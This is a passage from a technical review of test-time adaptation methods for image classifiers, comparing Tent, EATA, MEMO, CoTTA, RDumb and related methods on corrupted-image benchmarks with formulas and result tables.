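The weight $F_i$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions on clean images are to parameter $i$. The parameters that matter most for clean images therefore change least. EATA needs some clean images to estimate $F_i$, in addition to the trained network and the test images.

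### Test-time training

Test-time training changes more of the network and needs preparation during the original training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks to classify images and to predict how the images had been rotated, a pair of tasks that Liang and colleagues later used to repair FixMatch. The shared early layers have weights $\theta_g$, and the separate later layers have weights $\theta_m$ for classification and $\theta_s$ for rotation. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, $\ell_m+\ell_s$.

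For a test image $x$, the method uses the rotation loss alone to adjust the shared layers:

$$\theta_g'\approx\arg\min_{\theta_g}\ \ell_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_g)$$

It then classifies the image with $\theta_g'$ and $\theta_m$. As in the repair of FixMatch, this helps when the gradients of the two tasks point in similar directions.

The standard version takes ten gradient steps on cropped and flipped copies of one image, classifies the image and then discards the changes. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, which suits a stream of images whose corruption stays the same or changes slowly. On several ImageNet-C corruptions, the online version's accuracy rose substantially over the first 10,000 images and was still rising at the end of the 50,000.

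The benefit depends on whether the extra task suits the images. On a set of video frames, the standard version raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, compared with the same network without adaptation. Accuracy for aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that rotation is a less meaningful task for aeroplanes.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, test-time training had higher error than batch-norm adaptation on both CIFAR-10-C (17.5% vs. 17.3%) and CIFAR-100-C (45.0% vs. 42.6%). The extra task therefore brought no advantage over a method that needs no special training. But test-time training can work on a single image and doesn't require batch normalization.

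The comparison between test-time training and domain adaptation is less clear. Sun and colleagues found that online test-time training beat UDA-SS, a domain adaptation method, on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, with an average error of 20.4% against 22.6% for UDA-SS. In the later Tent experiments, UDA-SS was slightly ahead of test-time training on CIFAR-10-C, with 16.7% error, but behind on CIFAR-100-C.

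### Results across 75 conditions

An average over a whole benchmark can hide corruptions where adaptation does harm. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, therefore tested all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C separately. They used a Wide ResNet trained on clean images, with batches of 200, and reset it to the source model for each combination. They reimplemented EATA themselves. The table gives average accuracy.

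| Severity | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | Batch-norm adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.87% | 90.41% | 90.37% |
| 2 | 81.34% | 89.12% | 88.39% | 88.33% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 87.55% | 86.55% | 86.50% |
| 4 | 67.64% | 84.79% | 83.48% | 83.38% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 81.42% | 79.69% | 79.56% |

Across all 75 conditions, the mean gain was 13.29 points for Tent, 12.25 for EATA and 12.17 for batch-norm adaptation. Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that the confidence intervals for these gains overlap. However, the intervals mostly reflect how much the gain varies from one corruption to another, and Tent's average was highest at every severity.

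Tent gained about 28 points on noise and 15 on blur, but only 8 on digital corruptions and 5 on weather, where the source model was already fairly accurate. On the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, the source model scored 27.1%, batch-norm adaptation 63.7% and Tent 67.0%. These scores help to explain how Tent can work on a network that is wrong on nearly three quarters of its images. The new batch-norm statistics correct many predictions before Tent makes them more confident.

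Most of Tent's benefit on the CIFAR sets comes from the statistics alone, as the error rates at severity 5 in the next table show. The Wide ResNet figures are from Guha Majumdar and Saha, the 26-layer ResNet figures are from Wang and colleagues, and the ImageNet-C figures are from Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*.

| Test and network | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent | Share of Tent's gain from statistics |
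|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet | 43.5% | 20.4% | 18.6% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 26-layer ResNet | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100-C, 26-layer ResNet | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% | 82% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 68.5% | 57.3% | 55% |

Lowering entropy matters much more on ImageNet-C, where it accounts for almost half of the gain.

EATA's results in the 75-condition study were almost identical to those of batch-norm adaptation, with an average difference of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha infer that filtering can leave EATA with too few images to learn from. The similarity threshold they used, 0.05, probably explains this. Once the running average is spread evenly over $C$ classes, the cosine similarity between it and any prediction $p$ is

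$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{C}\,\lVert p\rVert}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sqrt C}$$

because the length $\lVert p\rVert$ of a list of probabilities is at most 1. With ten classes the similarity is therefore at least 0.32, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects every image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.03 and passes. EATA did much better on ImageNet-C, where Alfarra and colleagues measured 52.0% error, compared with 57.3% for Tent. The CIFAR-10-C result therefore reveals more about the threshold than about EATA.

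### The cost on clean and nearly clean images

Tent was less accurate than the source model in 6 of the 75 conditions: the three mildest levels of brightness change and the mildest level each of fog, contrast and defocus blur. Batch-norm adaptation and EATA were less accurate than the source model in these 6 and in a seventh, the second level of fog. The source model was already at least 90% accurate in all of these conditions, so adaptation had few errors to correct.

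The largest loss was 1.14 points, for Tent at the mildest brightness change. The source model's error there was at most 10%, so Tent increased the number of mistakes by at least 11%. Batch-norm adaptation alone lost 0.79 points in the same condition, so the new statistics seem to account for most of the loss. They probably hurt because statistics from 200 test images are less precise than those from the whole training set, which matters when the stored statistics are still nearly right.

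Even so, adaptation can be worthwhile when few images are badly corrupted. Tent gains 24.93 points on average at severity 5. If it loses 1.14 points on all other batches, it gives a net gain when the severity 5 batches make up more than $1.14/(1.14+24.93)$ of the total, or about 4.4%.

Direct measurements on clean images also show that adaptation raises error only slightly, if at all. Sun and colleagues measured 8.9% error for an ordinary network on clean CIFAR-10 images. Training it on rotation as well lowered this to 8.1%, and the standard form of test-time training lowered it by another 0.2 points. The online version, which keeps its updates, had 8.2% error, 0.1 points more than the jointly trained network without updates. On clean ImageNet images, the online version did 0.1 points worse than the ordinary network. Wang and colleagues report that Tent did not increase error on the original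 ImageNet images.

These tests adapted the network to clean images from the start. Accuracy on clean images can fall much further if the network has first adapted to corrupted ones. Alfarra and colleagues ran several methods through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions without a reset and then tested them on clean images. Methods that learn from every image, including Tent, tended to become significantly worse on the clean images, while EATA largely avoided this problem.

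Adaptation can also increase error under heavy corruption. With statistics from the test batch alone, ResNet-50's error on severe defocus blur rose from 82.1% to 85.0%. Combining the test-batch statistics with the stored ones lowered it to 80.1%, and also gave a lower average error over the 15 corruptions, 66.7% compared with 68.5%.

### Batch size and mixed corruptions

Larger batches give more precise statistics. Guha Majumdar and Saha varied the batch size on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, where the source model averaged 68.5% accuracy.

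| Batch size | Batch-norm adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3% | 83.8% |
| 128 | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| 512 | 83.6% | 84.8% |

Even batches of 32 gave most of the benefit. Tent did slightly worse with batches of 512 than with batches of 128, possibly because it updates only once per batch. On 10,000 test images, that means 20 updates instead of 79.

When images arrive one at a time, the usual solution is to use a network with group or layer normalization, which computes its statistics within each image. Tent can still adjust the scales and shifts. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet-C at severity 5 in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*. Adapting to one image at a time, Tent raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 51.6%, but accuracy fell from 15.9% to 8.8% on snow and from 26.5% to 15.9% on frost.

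Single-image adaptation can also depend heavily on chance. Shamsi and colleagues ran DeYO, another method that lowers entropy, five times on zoom blur, changing only the random seed. The final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so a user couldn't have picked out the best run by its entropy.

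When a batch contains mixed corruptions, one set of statistics can't suit all its images. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a batch contains two clean images with outputs of 2 and 6 and two foggy ones with outputs of 4 and 6. The mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.66. The foggy output of 4 then becomes −0.30, when it should be −1.

There are fewer measurements of this problem than of the effect of batch size. Shamsi and colleagues adapted several sets of scales and shifts at once and combined their predictions, and they report gains of 3 to 4 points over earlier methods on mixed corruptions. Gradual change seems easier to handle. When Sun and colleagues slowly increased the noise, online test-time training still did better than the same network without adaptation.

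*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows that batches also create a security risk, because malicious inputs can affect the predictions for ordinary inputs in the same batch.

### Skewed classes

Researchers usually shuffle the test images, so each batch contains a mixture of classes. But a camera on a motorway might record almost nothing but cars for an hour, and batch-norm adaptation can then correct for a property of cars as if it were an effect of the weather.

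Suppose the channel in the earlier example responds strongly to wheels, and four clear photographs of cars give outputs of 5, 5, 7 and 7. Normalizing with the stored statistics gives 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, all above the stored mean. The batch has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalizing with these statistics instead gives −1, −1, 1 and 1, so two of the cars now have the value that images without wheels had before.

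Networks with group normalization avoid this error but can still fail under Tent. When Shamsi and colleagues tested Tent on skewed classes, it lowered the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalization from 30.6% to 21.2%. On fog, accuracy fell from 33.6% to 1.0%. The network had probably begun to give most images the same few labels, which lowers entropy and is nearly correct while one class dominates. Tent raised the average accuracy of a vision transformer from 29.9% to 53.1%, but its accuracy fell to 4.3% on snow and 7.0% on frost.

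SAR was safer. It leaves out images with unreliable gradients and favours solutions that are stable under small parameter changes. It raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 35.9% and the transformer's to 56.0%. RoTTA handles skewed classes by keeping a balanced memory of recent images. Alfarra and colleagues found that RoTTA lowered error on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to 26.5% in a stream with skewed classes and changing corruptions. But when they also accounted for computing time, its error was 49.0%, worse than with no adaptation.

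### Compute time

Standard evaluations let each method finish with one batch before the next arrives, but a car's camera keeps recording whether or not the computer is ready. Alfarra and colleagues simulated this with a stream that delivers images as fast as the unadapted network can classify them. A method that takes three times as long adapts to only one batch in three, and the most recently adapted network classifies the others.

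The table gives ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with batches of 64. DDA uses an image-generating model to clean up each picture before classification.

| Method | Without time limit | With time limit |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Batch-norm adaptation, combined statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
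| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |

Batch-norm adaptation loses no accuracy under the time limit because it takes almost no extra time. Tent runs about three times slower than the stream and DDA 810 times slower, so DDA rarely adapts. EATA has the lowest error with and without the limit. Its filters use only the network's predictions, so it can skip the slow gradient calculation for rejected images. SAR needs gradients to decide which images to reject, and it loses its advantage over Tent under the limit.

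Many classifiers have more time between images than this limit allows. When the stream was eight or more times slower, SAR again did better than Tent. Time limits therefore matter for video but probably not for a laboratory that scans a few slides an hour.

The learning rate can matter as much as the time limit. On four corruptions, Tent's average error with no time limit was 56.4% at the lowest learning rate tried and 52.2% at a rate four times higher. Choosing the rate requires either labeled examples of the corruption or a guess, as with the domain adaptation methods in the WILDS experiments.

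### Vision transformers

Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, so they have no stored batch statistics to replace. Tent therefore lacks the step that produced most of its gain on the CIFAR sets. The results in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) fit this explanation. The table gives average accuracy on the corrupted images.

| Test and network | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | PEA |
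|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ViT-Tiny | 76.5% | 76.2% | 76.5% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 61.2% | 61.6% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.7% | 64.5% |

Tent and EATA gained nothing on the CIFAR sets and 3 to 5 points on ImageNet-C. PEA, a 2026 method, aligns the statistics of a transformer's internal features layer by layer without computing gradients. It works somewhat like batch-norm adaptation, but for networks without batch normalization, and it gained 7 to 14 points.

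Tent can improve accuracy much more with another transformer. Alfarra and colleagues used one with 29.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and Tent raised its accuracy to 45.0%, or to 38.9% under the time limit. The transformer that gained only 3.3 points started at 55.5%. A weaker network has more room to improve, so we can't assume that Tent will add the same number of points to a different network.

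Sabour and colleagues propose Drift-TTA, which trains small additions to a network so that its internal features for corrupted images move toward those for cleaner ones. At test time, the online version adjusts only the strength of each correction. It reached 78.2% on CIFAR-100-C, ahead of PEA. But before each test, Drift-TTA had already trained on the other 14 corruptions (for example, on shot noise before the test on Gaussian noise), while PEA had not. On the four ImageNet-C corruptions meant for tuning, Drift-TTA scored 68.4% after training on the other 15, compared with 67.6% for PEA and 62.9% for the unadapted transformer.

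### CLIP

Much recent work on test-time adaptation uses CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The gains on corrupted images can be very small. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep a running average of image features for each class, giving more weight to images that CLIP is more confident belong to it. They then combine CLIP's original prediction with one based on these averages. They report that this raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.7% to 26.3%, and accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 66.7% to 70.3%.

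The averages probably help less on corrupted images because they rely on CLIP's own predictions. CLIP classifies only 13.0% of images with Gaussian noise correctly, and the method scored 12.9%. On the brightness corruption, where CLIP starts at 55.0%, the method gained 1.6 points.

Other methods gain more by changing CLIP itself. BITTA adjusts the normalization layers for both images and text, and Sabour and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 25.7% to 31.9% on ImageNet-C and from 61.2% to 74.8% on CIFAR-10-C. But methods that compute gradients can be slow. In speed tests by Huang and colleagues, plain CLIP classified 89 images a second, their own method 82, and TPT, which tunes the text description for each image, about one. TPT also needed 27 times as much memory as CLIP.

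Higher accuracy can also come with less reliable confidence. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. BITTA and PEA both improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, but BITTA raised this error from 4.1% to 18.0% for CLIP, and PEA raised it from 11.5% to 33.4% for the vision transformer. This matters when a system passes uncertain cases to a person, because an overconfident model would pass on too few of its mistakes.

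## Consistency losses applied at test time

A consistency loss needs no labels, so a network can keep training with it after deployment. Tent and batch-norm adaptation use only the unaltered test images. MEMO and CoTTA also make altered copies of them, as UDA does with unlabeled training images. MEMO adapts to each image separately, restoring the original weights each time, while CoTTA keeps learning from a stream of images.

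### MEMO

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, adapt the network separately to each test image:

1. Make $B$ altered copies of the image with AugMix (32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for ImageNet).
2. Average the network's predictions for the copies.
3. Take one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of that average.
4. Classify the original image with the new weights, then go back to the old ones.

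If $p_i$ is the prediction for copy $i$, the loss is

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log\bar p(y),\qquad \bar p=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i$$

Suppose there are two classes and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) for three copies. The average is (0.7, 0.3), with an entropy of 0.611. The gradient pushes all three predictions towards the first class and is largest for the third, which is the least certain. If the step changes the predictions to (0.92, 0.08), (0.78, 0.22) and (0.64, 0.36), the average becomes (0.78, 0.22) and the entropy falls to 0.527. The loss doesn't use the true label, so the step would be the same if the second class were correct.

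The entropy of the average is the sum of two familiar quantities:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+\mathrm{JS}(p_1;\dots;p_B)$$

The average entropy of the individual predictions is Tent's loss, applied to the copies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is AugMix's consistency loss. In the example, these terms are 0.543 and 0.068, so most of the loss comes from low confidence. When copies disagree confidently, most of the loss comes from disagreement instead. For example, predictions of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) have an entropy of only 0.056 each, but their average has an entropy of 0.693.

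The table shows Zhang and colleagues' main results for corrupted and clean images. The CIFAR-10 network has no batch normalization, so batch-norm adaptation doesn't apply to it.

| Method | Clean CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10-C error | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 9.2% | 22.5% | 76.7% |
| Averaging predictions over copies, no learning | 7.3% | 19.9% | 77.9% |
| Batch-norm adaptation to one image | – | – | 71.4% |
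| MEMO | 7.3% | 19.6% | 69.9% |

On the CIFAR sets, averaging the predictions over augmented copies of an image without changing the network does almost as well as MEMO. On ImageNet-C, MEMO includes batch-norm adaptation to the single image, which accounts for 5.3 points of its 6.8-point reduction in mCE. Tent with batches of 64 images reached an mCE of 54.4%, so adapting to more images with the same corruption helped this ResNet-50 far more than adapting to more copies of one image.

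MEMO did better with a vision transformer designed for robustness, lowering its mCE from 49.4% to 40.6%, while the best version of Tent reached 44.7%. But the consistency term again contributed little. Minimizing only the average entropy of the predictions on the copies gave an mCE of 41.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, it gave 20.0% error, compared with 19.6% for the full loss.

MEMO also increased error on some corruptions. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, it cut error on JPEG compression from 28.3% to 21.7% but raised error on defocus blur from 24.1% to 26.4%. AugMix blends several altered versions of an image, which may remove too much of the detail left in a blurred image.

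MEMO's main drawback is that it is slow. With 64 copies, it took 0.97 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.03 seconds for batch-norm adaptation to one image. Making the copies took up most of that time, and using only four reduced it to 0.10 seconds. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) reports that a run on ImageNet-C took 38 times as long with MEMO as with Tent.

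### CoTTA

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed CoTTA for conditions that keep changing, such as those a car meets on a long drive. It uses a teacher and a student that both start as copies of the source model. For each batch of test images, it does the following:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities, which become the student's targets. If the source model has low confidence in an image, the target is the teacher's average prediction over 32 altered copies.
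2. The student takes a gradient step to bring its predictions on the unaltered images closer to these targets.
3. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ move slightly toward the student's weights $\theta$:
$$\theta'\leftarrow\alpha\theta'+(1-\alpha)\theta$$
4. Each student weight returns to its original value with a small probability, which was 1% in the CIFAR experiments.

The usual value of $\alpha$ is 0.999, so each update moves the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way to the student's. CoTTA's final predictions come from the teacher.

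The next table gives error at severity 5 when the 15 corruptions follow one another and the network never returns to the source model.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 46.4% | 82.4% |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 20.4% | 35.4% | 72.1% |
| Tent | 20.7% | 60.9% | 66.5% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 32.5% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error had risen to 90.4% by the last corruption, JPEG compression. This was more than twice the unadapted network's error. CoTTA still had a lower error than batch-norm adaptation at that point.

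On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA's averaged teacher alone gave 18.3% error. Averaging targets over altered copies lowered this to 17.4%, and also restoring weights lowered it to 16.2%. The copies account for 0.9 points of CoTTA's 4.2-point advantage over batch-norm adaptation. The copies include Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, so this small gain may not carry over to other conditions. These tests did not include clean images.

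CoTTA is faster than MEMO but slower than Tent. *EcoTTA* (2023) reports times for a ResNet-50 on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C that work out to about 15 milliseconds per image for CoTTA, 1.6 for Tent and 0.5 without adaptation. CoTTA also needed more than twice as much memory as Tent. When Alfarra and colleagues made the methods keep pace with a stream of ImageNet-C images, CoTTA's error rose from 61.5% to 68.0%, slightly worse than batch-norm adaptation's 66.7%.

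### Comparison with UDA's loss

UDA's full loss has a labeled part and a consistency part. MEMO and CoTTA keep only versions of the consistency part.

| | UDA | MEMO | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on labeled images | Cross-entropy with the true label | None | None |
| Target | The network's own prediction on a weakly augmented image, held fixed | The average prediction over the copies, which moves during the step | The teacher's prediction, held fixed |
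| Prediction that learns | On a strongly augmented copy | On every copy | On the unaltered image |
| Uncertain images | Left out | Included | Included, with targets averaged over copies |
| Pressure toward confidence | Sharpened targets | Low entropy | None added |
| Limit on drift | The labeled loss | A reset after every image | Slow averaging and restored weights |

UDA and CoTTA use strong augmentation for opposite purposes. UDA augments the images the network is learning to classify, which trains the network to ignore the changes. CoTTA augments the teacher's input images and averages the teacher's predictions over many copies, which is intended to produce a better target.

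The lack of a labeled loss matters most as updates accumulate. In UDA, that loss penalises the trivial solution of giving every image the same label, but there are no labels at test time. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, warn that any method that rewards confidence can reach this solution, and add a term that encourages varied predictions across images. Zhang and colleagues saw the problem in early experiments, where MEMO tended to predict the same label for every image when it kept its updates from one image to the next.

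### How errors accumulate

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two risks in long-term use. In catastrophic forgetting, the network loses what the source model learned. In error accumulation, a form of confirmation bias, the network learns from its own mistakes without the labeled images that limit this bias during training.

An averaged teacher slows this process without stopping it. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, split each change in the student's weights into a part $d_j$ that true labels would have produced and an error $\epsilon_j$ that comes from wrong targets. If we leave out CoTTA's restored weights, their equations imply that the teacher's weights after $n$ updates are

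$$\theta'_n=\theta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-\alpha^{\,n-j+1}\big)\,(d_j+\epsilon_j)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the source model's weights. With $\alpha=0.999$, about 63% of a student's error has reached the teacher after 1,000 updates, and more than 99% after 5,000. The teacher then gives worse targets, which lead to larger errors in the student.

The equation doesn't prove that a network will collapse, because errors in different directions could cancel out. Errors are more likely to add up if they keep pushing the network toward the same few classes. Whether the network collapses depends on the method and the images, and short tests may end before a collapse becomes visible.

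### Tests on 7.5 million images

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark to test adaptation over long periods. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions. Every image gets two corruptions, and over the run one gradually becomes stronger as the other fades. The benchmark adjusts their strengths to keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 roughly constant, at 34%, 17% or 2% depending on the difficulty level, so a fall in a method's accuracy can't be due to harder images.

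Press and colleagues say a method has collapsed if it does worse than the unadapted network. Their method, RDumb, uses EATA's rules for choosing images but replaces EATA's penalty on weight changes with a reset to the source model every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet-C sequence | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
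| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA looked stable on the shorter sequence but collapsed at all three levels of CCC. Mummadi and colleagues' method also collapsed, with 7.7% accuracy at the medium level, even though it has a loss term that encourages varied predictions. Batch-norm adaptation can't accumulate errors because it learns nothing from one batch to the next. Among the earlier methods that do learn across batches, only EATA avoided collapse with this network. With a vision transformer at the medium level, EATA fell to 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

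Resets do little harm because adaptation is fast. On the four corruptions reserved for tuning, EATA without its penalty reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then slowly declined. The reset interval also didn't need to be exact. On the same corruptions, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 updates and 46.4% with one every 2,000, though it was only 42.1% with one every 125.

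At the hard level of CCC, EATA was more accurate than RDumb with four of the nine networks tested. Still, it is striking that a rule as simple as RDumb's matched or beat methods designed to prevent collapse. In these experiments CoTTA restored 0.1% of the student's weights at each update, so an average weight returned to its original value about as often as in RDumb. CoTTA still collapsed, possibly because its weights return at different times, so the network is never wholly free of earlier errors. But the two methods also use different losses, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

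Resetting only when the network is about to fail would be better, but that moment is hard to detect. Press and colleagues found that the weights kept growing under entropy minimization, but grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed. *RDumb++* (2026) develops a version of resetting that accounts for drift in the stream.

### A teacher with fixed weights

Another remedy, proposed by Sójka and colleagues, is an "intransigent teacher" that keeps the source model's weights throughout, which amounts to setting $\alpha$ to 1. Only the student learns, and it makes the final predictions. Noisy Student also fixes its teacher during each round of training. Because the two networks see differently altered versions of an image, the student doesn't simply copy its teacher.

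The team made this change to four existing methods, including CoTTA, RoTTA and AdaContrast. AdaContrast trains a network to produce similar internal features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. To test how the methods perform over long use, the team repeated standard test sequences 20 times and used one run of CCC at medium difficulty. The table gives average accuracy on corrupted images with batches of 64.

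| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 times | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 79.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| RDumb | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| AdaContrast | 81.8% | 18.8% | 2.4% |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 85.4% | 40.4% | 23.6% |
| RoTTA | 82.3% | 13.2% | 1.1% |
| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 79.7% | 32.9% | 21.7% |
| CoTTA | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
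| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 26.3% |

The fixed teacher prevented the worst failures. The full study covered four methods, two batch sizes and five tests, two of which used drawings and other styles instead of corruptions. The original method ended at least a point below the unadapted network in 21 of these 40 cases, compared with only three when the teacher was fixed. The fixed teacher also kept steady the share of images that the source model classified correctly but the student got wrong, which usually rose with an averaged teacher.

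A fixed teacher prevents collapse but doesn't ensure good adaptation. With batches of 64, batch-norm adaptation had an average accuracy of 46.4% over the five tests. Three of the four methods with fixed teachers did worse, including CoTTA at 45.1%, and only AdaContrast did better, at 50.4%. The "fixed" teacher also still recomputes its batch-norm statistics, and keeping the original statistics in CoTTA's teacher lowered average accuracy on the four repeated tests by 11.1 points.

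A simpler experiment used CoTTA's consistency loss without restoring any weights. With an averaged teacher, accuracy was 7.9% on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence and 1.6% on CCC. With a fixed teacher, it was 31.3% and 27.2%, almost exactly the accuracy of batch-norm adaptation. The consistency loss therefore greatly reduced accuracy with an averaged teacher and had little effect with a fixed one. AdaContrast's contrastive loss was more useful, reaching 36.9% and 31.8% with a fixed teacher.

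### How far the teacher should change

CoTTA scored 52.8% on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence, the best of any method tested, and keeping the teacher fixed lowered its score by 17.4 points. A teacher that can change may eventually become much better than the source model. But this result may partly reflect the test, which repeats the same images 20 times. CoTTA collapsed on CCC, where the crops and combinations of corruptions keep changing.

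Sójka and colleagues also varied how fast CoTTA's teacher moves. The table gives average accuracy over 20 repetitions.

| $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14.9% | 23.6% |
| 0.999 (usual value) | 55.9% | 52.8% |
| 0.9995 | 68.6% | 55.1% |
| 0.9999 | 78.3% | 50.9% |
| 1 (fixed teacher) | 68.4% | 35.4% |

A teacher updated very slowly beat a fixed one on both sets. On a sequence extended to 100 repetitions, however, CoTTA with $\alpha=0.9999$ fell below the version with a fixed teacher. The best update speed therefore depends on how long the system will run, which its users may not know. Restoring weights, as CoTTA does, doesn't remove this problem. On the repeated ImageNet-C sequence, accuracy was 53.5% without restoration, slightly higher than with the usual setting.

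These results suggest limiting how far the teacher changes in total as well as how fast, because even a teacher that changes slowly can drift arbitrarily far in a long enough stream. The team also tried letting the teacher change during the first repetition and then fixing it. Compared with a teacher fixed from the start, this raised CoTTA's accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet-C and 3.7 on CIFAR-10-C, but lowered AdaContrast's by 2.0 and 0.1 points respectively. Letting the teacher change early therefore sometimes helps, but it is hard to know when to stop without labels.

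Periodic resets also limit the total change. RDumb, which uses them, had the highest average accuracy in the study with batches of 64, at 53.3%. With batches of 10, AdaContrast with a fixed teacher did better, at 48.8% compared with 46.2% for RDumb. RDumb's accuracy also drops sharply just after each reset, which could be a problem for a system that must always be reliable.

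## Robust training and test-time adaptation compared and combined

Robust training and test-time adaptation can be combined, because methods such as Tent can start from almost any trained network. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) adapted networks trained with ordinary training, AugMix, Noisy Student, domain adaptation and pretraining on billions of images. Their results show how well each approach works alone and how much adaptation improves a network that is already robust.

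### Robust pseudo-labeling

Like Tent, their main method recomputes the batch-norm statistics and then learns new scales and shifts from unlabeled test images. For the learning step, they tried Tent's entropy loss and three losses that use pseudo-labels from a teacher, which starts as a copy of the network. Both the teacher and the student take unaugmented images as input. Soft pseudo-labeling uses all the teacher's probabilities as the target, and hard pseudo-labeling uses only its top class.

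Many pseudo-labels on corrupted images are wrong, so the team also tried a loss from research on training with wrong labels. If $i$ is the teacher's top class and $p_i$ is the probability that the student gives it, the loss is

$$\ell=\frac{1-p_i^{\,q}}{q}$$

As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\ln p_i$. At $q=1$ it is $1-p_i$, which is less sensitive to wrong labels. Rusak and colleagues set $q$ to 0.8 and call the method robust pseudo-labeling.

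The difference is largest for uncertain images. Cross-entropy pushes up the score of class $i$ with a gradient of size $1-p_i$, while the robust loss uses $p_i^{\,q}(1-p_i)$. If the student gives the pseudo-label a probability of 0.1, the gradients are 0.90 and 0.14. At 0.9 they are 0.10 and 0.09. Cross-entropy therefore gives the largest gradients to the least certain images, which are the most likely to have wrong pseudo-labels. The robust loss has its largest gradient at a probability of about 0.44, so it acts somewhat like a gradual version of FixMatch's confidence threshold.

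The table gives a ResNet-50's mCE on the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning.

| Adaptation | mCE on tuning corruptions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| New batch-norm statistics only | 60.2% |
| Soft pseudo-labels | 60.1% |
| Hard pseudo-labels, best threshold | 51.9% |
| Entropy minimization | 50.0% |
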